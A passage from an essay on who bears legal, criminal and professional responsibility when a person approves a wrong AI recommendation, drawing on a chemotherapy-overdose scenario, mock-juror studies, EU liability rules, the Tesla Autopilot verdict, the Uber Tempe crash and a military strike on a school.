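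A report of 14 September 2026 by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, quoted by Crick, similarly warns that human involvement does not become meaningful just because someone is in the loop. It says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

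The committee's standard is demanding. In experiments, reviewers often moved towards a machine's wrong answer even after recording their own, so an organisation can't be sure it meets the standard without testing its reviewers. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. These recommendations to the government do not change the law.

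In the EU, much will depend on prEN 18229-1, a draft technical standard for logging, transparency and human oversight under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the draft was still confidential and had not been released for public comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year and had agreed to publish the most delayed standards directly after a successful vote on the public draft.

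A standard could require providers to supply test cases with known errors, and to design logs that record how long each review took and what the reviewer opened. A weaker standard could require little more than a working stop button and a training manual. Providers that follow a recognised standard are presumed compliant, so those following the weaker one would get that presumption even if nobody had counted the errors that reviewers stop.

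## Who pays when a person approves a wrong machine recommendation

A court may be the first to look closely at a human review, after the reviewer has missed an error that injured someone. Suppose the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug is 900 milligrams every three weeks. A hospital's software recommends 4,500 milligrams for a woman with ovarian cancer, her oncologist approves it, and the overdose permanently damages her kidneys. She needs $2 million to cover care and lost earnings. That sum is invented, but the doses come from a scenario that legal researchers have used to study such cases. She can try to recover the money from the oncologist, the hospital or the software's provider.

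### Three possible defendants

Her claim against the oncologist would be for negligence. In American law, she must prove that the oncologist owed her a duty of care, breached it, and injured her by doing so. Doctors owe this duty to every patient they treat, so the argument would be about the breach. The oncologist breached the duty if the treatment fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent oncologist would have done in the same circumstances. Few competent oncologists would give five times the usual dose without a strong reason, and a recommendation from software is probably not enough. The patient must also show that the dose, not the cancer, damaged her kidneys.

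*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may also be liable, for disregarding available information. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from an American surgeons' society, states that surgeons are clearly responsible for the decisions they make while delivering care, but asks whether anyone else should share responsibility when a surgeon acts on flawed AI advice.

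The hospital is the most obvious party to hold liable. An employer is liable for negligence that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the oncologist as one of its own and the patient relied on that. In either case, the claim fails if the oncologist acted reasonably.

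A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. Pennsylvania's courts, for example, require hospitals to keep their equipment safe, select competent doctors, oversee the people who practise there, and adopt adequate rules for patient care. The patient could argue that the hospital bought the software without checking how it performed on people like her, or gave the oncologist only two minutes for each prescription. Courts have had few chances to apply these duties to AI. The duties would help patients because the hospital, not the oncologist, decides how much time the oncologist has for each review.

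The patient could sue the provider for negligence or under product liability law. Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the seller took all reasonable care. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, in design, and in warnings or instructions. The design might be defective if the provider trained its model on too few patients with weak kidneys, and the warnings might be defective if the provider knew about the problem and didn't tell the hospital. But most American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, and have tended to see it as a service that advises the doctor who makes the decision.

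### How an approval protects the provider

The oncologist's approval gives the provider other defences. Under the learned-intermediary rule, which American courts developed for prescription drugs, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the software displayed a clear warning about weak kidneys and the oncologist ignored it, the patient's claim of inadequate warning would probably fail. If there was no warning, she may still have to show that one would have changed the oncologist's decision, which would be harder if the oncologist testified to never reading the warnings.

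The rule concerns warnings, so it doesn't excuse a defective design. The provider can still argue that the oncologist's independent judgement caused the injury. A court that fully accepts this will treat the approval as breaking the chain of causation between the software and the injury. More often, the argument may only reduce the provider's share of the damages. The patient's best reply is that automation bias is well documented, so the provider should have foreseen that some doctors would approve a bad dose.

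Federal law blocks most state-law claims that a medical device was unsafe if the FDA has given the device its most demanding form of approval, as the Supreme Court held in 2008. Nearly all AI medical devices are sold through an easier route, in which the company shows that its product is similar to one already on sale. A 1996 ruling lets patients sue over devices sold this way.

Providers of software that the FDA does not regulate have no such protection. But some of this software is exempt from the device rules only because a doctor can independently review its recommendations. The provider can therefore argue in court that the oncologist could and should have checked the dose. The hospital, not the provider, then has to answer for whether it allowed enough time for the check.

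### Why the standard of care favours routine treatment

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen set out how American malpractice law would probably treat a doctor who uses AI. Their scheme combines three questions: whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. Applied to the chemotherapy example, it gives eight results:

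| Software recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient harmed? | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Right | Follows it | No | No |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Follows it | Yes | No |
| Usual dose | Right | Gives the high dose | Yes | **Yes** |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Gives the high dose | No | No |
| High dose | Right | Follows it | No | No |
| High dose | Wrong | Follows it | Yes | **Yes** |
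| High dose | Right | Gives the usual dose | Yes | No |
| High dose | Wrong | Gives the usual dose | No | No |

The doctor is liable only after giving the high dose and harming the patient. What the software recommended makes no difference.

The risk of liability can discourage doctors from following good advice. Suppose the software recommends a higher dose than usual for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms ten patients and may be liable to all ten, while one who always gives the usual dose leaves 90 patients worse off but is probably liable to none. A doctor isn't liable for a high dose that works, but can't know in advance which doses will. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the scholars' conclusion that the legally safest use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool".

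The standard of care can change, because it depends largely on what competent doctors do. American courts often protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. If enough oncologists come to rely on software recommendations, following a wrong one might no longer count as negligence. Rejecting a correct one might eventually become negligent, though the respectable minority rule would probably protect traditional practice for some time.

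### What mock jurors thought

Juries often decide American malpractice trials, and jurors may not reason as the scheme predicts. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of the chemotherapy case, all ending in harm, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

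Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans in 2023. The average ratings were as follows:

| Software recommended | Doctor gave | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| High dose | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
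| High dose | Usual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Usual dose | High dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Under the legal scheme, the oncologist in the second row, who approved the overdose, should fare worse than the one in the third row, who gave the usual dose against the software's advice. In 2020 the participants judged the doctor who approved the overdose slightly more favourably, and in 2023 there was no meaningful difference in either country. Participants seem to have cared both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the software.

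Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall. They thought following the software's unusual advice was as reasonable as following its standard advice, but they rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who followed it (6.03).

The participants gave ratings out of 7 rather than verdicts, and they did so without hearing opposing experts or deliberating. About a third of the Americans who finished the 2020 survey failed its comprehension checks, although including them did not change the result. Both experiments used the same story about one drug.

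A study in *NEJM AI* asked more directly about fault. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

- If the case involved no AI, it was just over 56%.
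- If the AI had missed the bleed too, it was 50%.
- If the AI had found the bleed, it was nearly 75%.
- If the AI had missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its "nothing found" results were wrong, it was about a third.

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. Participants saw this as careless when the AI had found the bleed, but as more excusable when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the defence, perhaps because they had assumed the AI was nearly perfect.

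Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later study by some of the same researchers, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it once beforehand.

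### What this means for a reviewer who wants to overrule

These results suggest that a reviewer takes a legal risk by disagreeing with the machine, especially when the machine recommends standard care or reports something dangerous. But every mock juror judged a case in which the patient had already been harmed. A reviewer also has to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm, as Tobia and colleagues emphasise.

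Suppose the oncologist thinks the high dose has a 20% chance of causing serious injury and the usual dose a 5% chance. Suppose a jury would blame the oncologist for 30% of injuries that followed the software's advice and 50% of those that followed an override. The oncologist's chance of being held liable is 20% × 30% = 6% for approving the high dose and 5% × 50% = 2.5% for overruling the software. An oncologist who is fairly confident that the software is wrong therefore has legal as well as medical reasons to overrule it.

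The incentive is worse when agreeing costs the reviewer little. If an AI system flags a scan that looks normal, the radiologist can order another scan, and the patient or an insurer pays for it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists are pushed to go along with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. A hospital's radiologists may then rarely overrule a warning, whether it is correct or false.

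Reading the case and recording a judgement before seeing the machine's answer seems to be good legal protection, although experiments found that it did little to stop reviewers from adopting a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports the advice that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a machine's recommendation, and give a better reason than that the system produced it. This advice is becoming more relevant in England, where the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

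### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes it easier to claim against the provider. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. Older products stay under rules from 1985. The directive treats software as a product, so a European court would not have to decide whether the dosing software was a service.

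The patient still has to prove that the software was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This might include test results for patients with weak kidneys. If the provider doesn't comply, the court must presume that the software was defective.

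A court must also presume a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in foreseeable use. Once the court has established a defect, it must presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link when the patient shows that it is likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

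Article 13 may be the most important provision for human vetoes. It prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to an injured person because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the injury. If the software was defective and the oncologist was careless, the patient can claim the full $2 million (or its equivalent) from the provider, which can then try to recover a share from the hospital. The oncologist's approval no longer protects the provider from the patient's claim, unless the court concludes from it that the software wasn't defective or didn't cause the injury.

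The directive doesn't cover a hospital that only uses the software, so a claim against it still depends on national negligence law. But the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the dosing model on its own patients' data might therefore take on the provider's liability.

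The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses. A patient harmed because an insurer's software wrongly recommended refusing a scan might have a claim under the directive, but a person wrongly refused a loan would not.

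### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer notes that nothing has replaced it.

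The proposal's withdrawal matters less for human vetoes than it may seem, because its introductory text excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person made the decision. The stated rationale was that such harm can be traced to a human act as easily as any other. The proposal would therefore not have helped the chemotherapy patient. That rationale leaves out how hard it may be to prove that the person was at fault, particularly if most doctors would have trusted the same advice.

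The proposal still has supporters. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. A Green member rejected the argument that liability would hold back innovation, saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. A new proposal would help patients like the one in the example only if it also covered advice that a person had approved.

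### California, contracts and insurance

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so neither the hospital nor the provider could use that defence. But the law preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The provider can still blame the oncologist, so AB 316 matters most when no human approved the decision.

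The contract between the hospital and the software provider may shift the cost between them again, but it generally can't take away the patient's claim, because she never signed it. Software contracts often require the user to verify every output and limit the provider's liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the hospital pays $150,000 a year for the dosing software and settles with the patient for $2 million. Even if the provider was half to blame, the hospital might recover $150,000 instead of $1 million.

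Such terms also appear outside medicine. ActuIA reports that the American bank JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by an AI agent. The EU directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people, but businesses can still divide the cost among themselves.

A provider can also accept liability by contract. Digital Diagnostics, an American company whose software detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries from its system. This gives hospitals useful evidence that the company expects few injuries, since the promise would otherwise be expensive. But the promise is worth only as much as the company's assets and insurance, so a start-up with $1 million in the bank couldn't pay a $2 million claim without insurance.

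Insurance for AI has become less certain. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. In Bauer's model, such exclusions leave AI providers with only their own capital to back their promises. The clauses don't directly affect a doctor's malpractice insurance, which is a separate policy, but a hospital could find that neither its own general policy nor the AI provider's covers a claim. An insurer can instead make cover conditional on precautions, such as a pharmacist's check of any dose above twice the usual amount. Such conditions would probably prevent more injuries than exclusions would.

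### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing the blame

A car crash led to one of the clearest verdicts on how to divide fault between a manufacturer and the person supervising its machine. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on, when he dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside a parked SUV.

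Autopilot required McGee to watch the road and take over when necessary, so his role resembled that of a person on the loop. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had overstated what it could do.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence amply supported it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

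Tesla's appeal is pending in the regional federal appeals court. In July a business coalition filed a brief objecting to what it sees as a new duty to adopt non-standard safety features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, order a new trial, or at least reduce the punitive damages.

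The two sides agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but they disagree about which compensation counts. If only Tesla's share counts, punitive damages are limited to $129 million and Tesla would owe $172 million in total. If the full compensation of $129 million counts, the limit is $387 million and the award stands.

If the verdict stands, other manufacturers will find it harder to argue that a careless supervisor relieves them of all responsibility. They may respond by checking whether drivers are watching the road, or by disabling a system where it isn't safe to use. The verdict is weaker evidence about the chemotherapy case, because an oncologist is a trained professional with a duty to the patient, and the software only advises. The victims in Florida were also strangers who had no part in choosing the system.

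The division of fault also determined how much the victims could collect from Tesla. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla did not owe the other $86 million in compensation. Under a rule like the EU directive's, a manufacturer found to have sold a defective car would owe the victims all $129 million and would have to recover the driver's $86 million share from the driver. This protects victims better, since few drivers could pay that much.

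### Making only reviewers with real control liable

Better software may leave more injured people unable to claim compensation. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, point out that once an AI system is more accurate than doctors, a doctor who follows it will usually be acting reasonably. Injuries should become rarer, but people who are still injured will find negligence harder to prove. Reformers disagree about whether to change the liability of the reviewer, the deployer or the provider, or to compensate patients regardless of fault.

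One proposal would hold reviewers liable only if they had real control. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents a version based on Spanish and French law. The reviewer must have had the relevant information, understood how the system worked, had a real chance to contradict it, and had the power to intervene. An oncologist with two minutes to review a recommendation and no access to the patient's kidney tests would probably not meet these conditions.

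Silva Urdaneta would still require proof that the poor review caused the harm. The French doctrine of loss of a chance can help here, because it compensates a person for losing an opportunity to avoid an injury. If a proper review would have caught the overdose 40% of the time and the patient's loss is €2 million, a court might award €800,000. A hospital's measured catch rate could become important evidence in such a case, which might make some hospitals reluctant to measure it.

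Silva Urdaneta's proposal is fairer to reviewers and removes some of the reason to employ them as scapegoats. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* cites a similar argument that making clinicians the sole focus of liability is not "fair, just and reasonable". The main objection is that the patient may have nobody to sue, because the proposal does not automatically transfer liability to the hospital or the provider. The patient would have to show who controlled the conditions that mattered. Reviewers might also find it safer not to learn how the system works, unless the law treats avoidable ignorance as a fault.

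### Requiring deployers to make review workable

Another proposal concentrates on the organisation that sets up the review. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand used to define negligence. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

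*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the hospital could have a pharmacist check every unusually high dose for $30,000 a year, and that this would prevent one $2 million injury every 20 years. The check would prevent an average of $100,000 in harm a year, so leaving it out would be negligent. But if the software detects patterns that doctors can't, the burden of verifying its output approaches infinity, as Htin points out, and a court can't sensibly blame the doctor for failing to verify it.

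Htin would therefore hold a deployer negligent if it had a person review a system's recommendations without designing the review around what people can reliably do. In high-stakes settings, a hospital would have to show doctors when a case fell outside the range of the model's training data, train them with examples of the model's failures, and sometimes have them record their reasoning before seeing its output. This liability would give the hospital a reason to spend money on review instead of blaming the reviewer afterwards.

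Providers would have a related duty. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the provider was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Organisations can satisfy both duties on paper. A hospital could buy the training, display the warnings and still give its doctors only two minutes to review each prescription. A court could reduce this problem by asking for evidence that reviewers catch planted errors, but such tests are expensive for a small clinic.

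### Strict liability for providers

Making AI providers pay regardless of fault would give them a strong reason to prevent errors. This is useful because a provider can often correct an error once for every hospital, while each hospital would have to train its doctors to notice it. Injured patients would also no longer have to show who had been careless.

Existing product liability does not cover every wrong output, because it requires a defect. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each identify 97% of patients with a particular cancer but miss different people. Neither system is defective merely because it missed someone the other would have found. To compensate every patient missed, the law would have to make providers liable for wrong outputs as well as defective products.

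Making software providers liable for every injury could discourage the use of software that makes treatment safer. Suppose doctors working alone seriously injure 15 patients a year, five of them through negligence, and software would reduce the total to ten. At $2 million per injury, a hospital without the software pays $10 million for the five negligent injuries. A provider liable for all ten injuries that occur with the software pays $20 million and passes the cost on in its price. The hospital may keep the more dangerous method because it is cheaper. This problem would disappear if hospitals also paid for every injury, with or without AI.

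Htin also objects that strict liability could make open-source developers responsible for uses they can't control, and that it fits badly with systems that change after release. The second objection is less convincing, since the EU directive can hold a manufacturer liable for defects in updates under its control. Strict liability may also make reviewers less careful if they expect the provider to pay for their mistakes. Letting the provider recover part of the money from a careless hospital would preserve some of the reviewers' incentive to be careful.

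### A shared or no-fault fund

A no-fault fund would compensate the patient without deciding who was to blame. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974, and it covers personal injuries of all kinds. Between 1992 and 2005, patients injured by treatment had to show medical error. Since then, it has generally been enough that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's health. Claims handlers collect the evidence. Patients can appeal but can't sue for damages. General taxation and a levy on earnings pay for treatment injuries.

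Under this test, the chemotherapy patient would probably receive compensation, because permanent kidney damage from five times the usual dose is not an ordinary result of treatment. She would not have to learn how the model worked or prove that the oncologist had been careless. But she might receive less than $2 million, because a fund can set its own payment levels.

Holm and colleagues suggest that a fund for AI injuries could collect contributions from the state and from the companies that design and make the systems. Doctors might report errors more readily if reporting didn't expose them to lawsuits. The most common objection is cost, because more injured people would qualify. New Zealand's reforms did make compensation for medical injuries more expensive. Savings on lawyers and experts would offset some of the added cost.

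A fund could also weaken the incentive to prevent injuries. If every provider paid the same contribution, one with twice as many injuries per patient would pay no more than its competitors. Holm and colleagues would let the fund recover money from a provider whose design or manufacturing caused the harm. The fund could also recover money from a hospital that rushed its reviewers, or charge higher contributions to organisations with worse records. It would then need to investigate causes, but the patient would already have been paid and the fund could look for patterns across hundreds of cases.

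## Criminal, command and professional responsibility of the person who approved

Unlike a no-fault fund, a criminal court has to decide who was to blame. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act, and the prosecution must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. A hospital can pay damages for its oncologist's mistake, but an oncologist convicted of a crime must serve the sentence personally.

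Suppose the patient who received five times the usual dose of chemotherapy had died. In a civil case, it would be enough to show that a competent oncologist would have checked the dose. American states typically require a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do for negligent homicide, and often require recklessness for more serious charges, meaning that the oncologist knew of a grave risk and ignored it. An oncologist who clicked past a warning that the dose could kill would have a much weaker defence than one who had two minutes, no warning and no access to the kidney tests.

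### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, partly to prevent hard stops for false alarms and partly to let the driver take over. After that second, the car could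 no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the severity of a crash.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. Phone records show a video was streaming throughout the trip. Vasquez's lawyers said the video was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while Vasquez looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This is a small margin, but Vasquez probably had enough time, unlike the operator who had to walk to a hand valve.

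Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, but the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant caused a death. Because of the plea, no jury decided which phone Vasquez was looking at or how much Uber's choices mattered.

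An Arizona prosecutor reviewed the evidence in 2019 and concluded that Uber was not criminally liable, so the company faced no charges (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement also spared the company a court precedent on liability for self-driving cars.

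The NTSB does not assign legal fault. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also found that Uber's weak safety culture had contributed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the braking system's radar might interfere with the test system. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had sometimes met people crossing away from crosswalks, yet the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross there. Uber could monitor its drivers but did so inadequately. Five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, according to Streetsblog USA.

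Prosecutors can more easily prove a crime by one person who looked at a phone than by a company whose choices were made by many engineers and managers, most of whom could give a technical reason for their part. Some legal systems do convict companies. In September 2026 a Paris court found the airline Swiftair guilty of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash that killed 116 people, and fined it €225,000 (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026). The verdict came more than 12 years after the crash, and the fine was less than €2,000 per death.

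### Elish's moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone is a person held responsible for a failure over which they had only limited control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to Airbus, which knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish also points out that automation leaves pilots less practised, yet they have to take control when something has already gone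 wrong.

The Tempe case supports Elish's account of who gets blamed. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The driver was the only person convicted.

The case fits less well on control, because Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The NTSB called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have expected that some driver would eventually look away. But a typical lapse can still be culpable. The law expects long-distance lorry drivers to keep their eyes on the road even when they are bored. I think the stronger complaint is that Uber and Vasquez both had a real chance to prevent the crash, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

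Another difficulty is that the idea depends on a separate judgement about who deserves the blame. Without one, any criticism of an operator could count as an example. Elish also describes a case in which lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer's software rather than the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had no way to see the error, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry. Elish's article concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so it can't establish that courts usually convict the wrong person.

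### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of this responsibility before a car goes on the road. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how the car behaves. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat commits no offence because of how it drives. If the car runs a red light, for example, the regulator pursues the company.

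The car may ask the person to take over, but must give them enough time. When that time runs out, the immunity ends and the person is responsible for the driving again, even if they ignored the request. They must also remain fit to drive, and the immunity doesn't cover matters such as illegal parking.

The regulator can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or withdraw its authorisation. A company that hides or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies as a result. A company that gave honest safety information about a car that later killed someone would usually face regulatory penalties instead, although the worst failures could still be corporate manslaughter. Some bereaved families will consider this too lenient.

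The Act would not have protected Vasquez. Uber's car relied on a person ready to intervene, so it could not have qualified as self-driving, and safety drivers in British trials remain responsible for the driving. However, the Act stops a company from telling customers that a car drives itself while relying on them to catch its mistakes. The equivalent in medicine would be to certify software to prescribe alone, relieve the doctor of blame for its prescriptions, and hold the provider responsible for them. The government has been aiming to bring the full driving scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

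### The duty to verify a target, and the war crime of attacking civilians

A person who approves a military strike has no comparable immunity. Under Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on all states. Feasibility depends on the time, information and equipment available. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders who use AI to find targets must also assess the system's reliability, and that having a person make the final decision does not by itself satisfy the duty.

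Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that an attack can violate the laws of war without being a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians or civilian buildings. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that the Minab strike falls well short of this definition if it resulted from an old database entry and nobody involved knew the building was a school.

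Other lawyers would accept recklessness as enough for a war crime, as the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that individuals who acted recklessly enough at Minab may be guilty of one. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures reported at Minab were so obvious that those responsible could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk.

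That seems too strong for an officer who saw only the old record. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that record gave reviewers little reason to doubt the target. A person who never noticed a risk has not consciously accepted it, even if it would have been easy to notice.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove about a 20-second approval

Suppose a system identifies a building as a weapons store and recommends a strike, an officer approves it after 20 seconds, and the building turns out to be a clinic. The short review time matters more for some charges than for others.

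| Possible charge | What the prosecutor must prove about the officer | How much the 20 seconds helps |
|---|---|---|
| War crime that requires intent | Meant to attack a building that the officer knew to be civilian | Very little |
| War crime where recklessness is enough | Knew of a serious risk that it was civilian and went ahead anyway | Somewhat, if the officer had seen a warning |
| Dereliction of duty under US military law | Had a duty to check, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it | A lot, if a proper check was possible |

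The prosecutor would need to know what was on the officer's screen. If it displayed an eight-year-old image and a button to request a new one, the officer had a reason to check and a way to do so. If it displayed only "weapons store, 94% confidence", the case against the officer is weaker. An officer whose orders required three approvals a minute could argue that further checking was not feasible, and attention would then turn to whoever set the pace.

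A known error rate raises a harder question. Suppose the officer knows that 10% of the system's recommendations are wrong and approves 100 in a shift without checking any. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one target is wrong is

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997.

The officer can be almost certain of approving at least one wrong target that day, even though each target is 90% likely to be right. A charge of intentionally attacking the clinic concerns one building, so being nearly certain that some target in the shift was wrong may not prove intent. It is better evidence of recklessness, because the officer knew of the risk and had a way to reduce it.

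Just Security considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge over Minab. It carries much lighter penalties than a war crime and applies only to uniformed service members. A civilian analyst who failed to update the database, or an engineer at the company that built the software, could not normally be charged with it.

The military's record doesn't suggest that such prosecutions are likely. According to another Lawfare article, the United States called a 2015 attack on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident". The military disciplined 16 people over it but brought no criminal charges. The United States called a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians a "tragic mistake", and the military punished nobody.

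### Command responsibility and the responsibility gap

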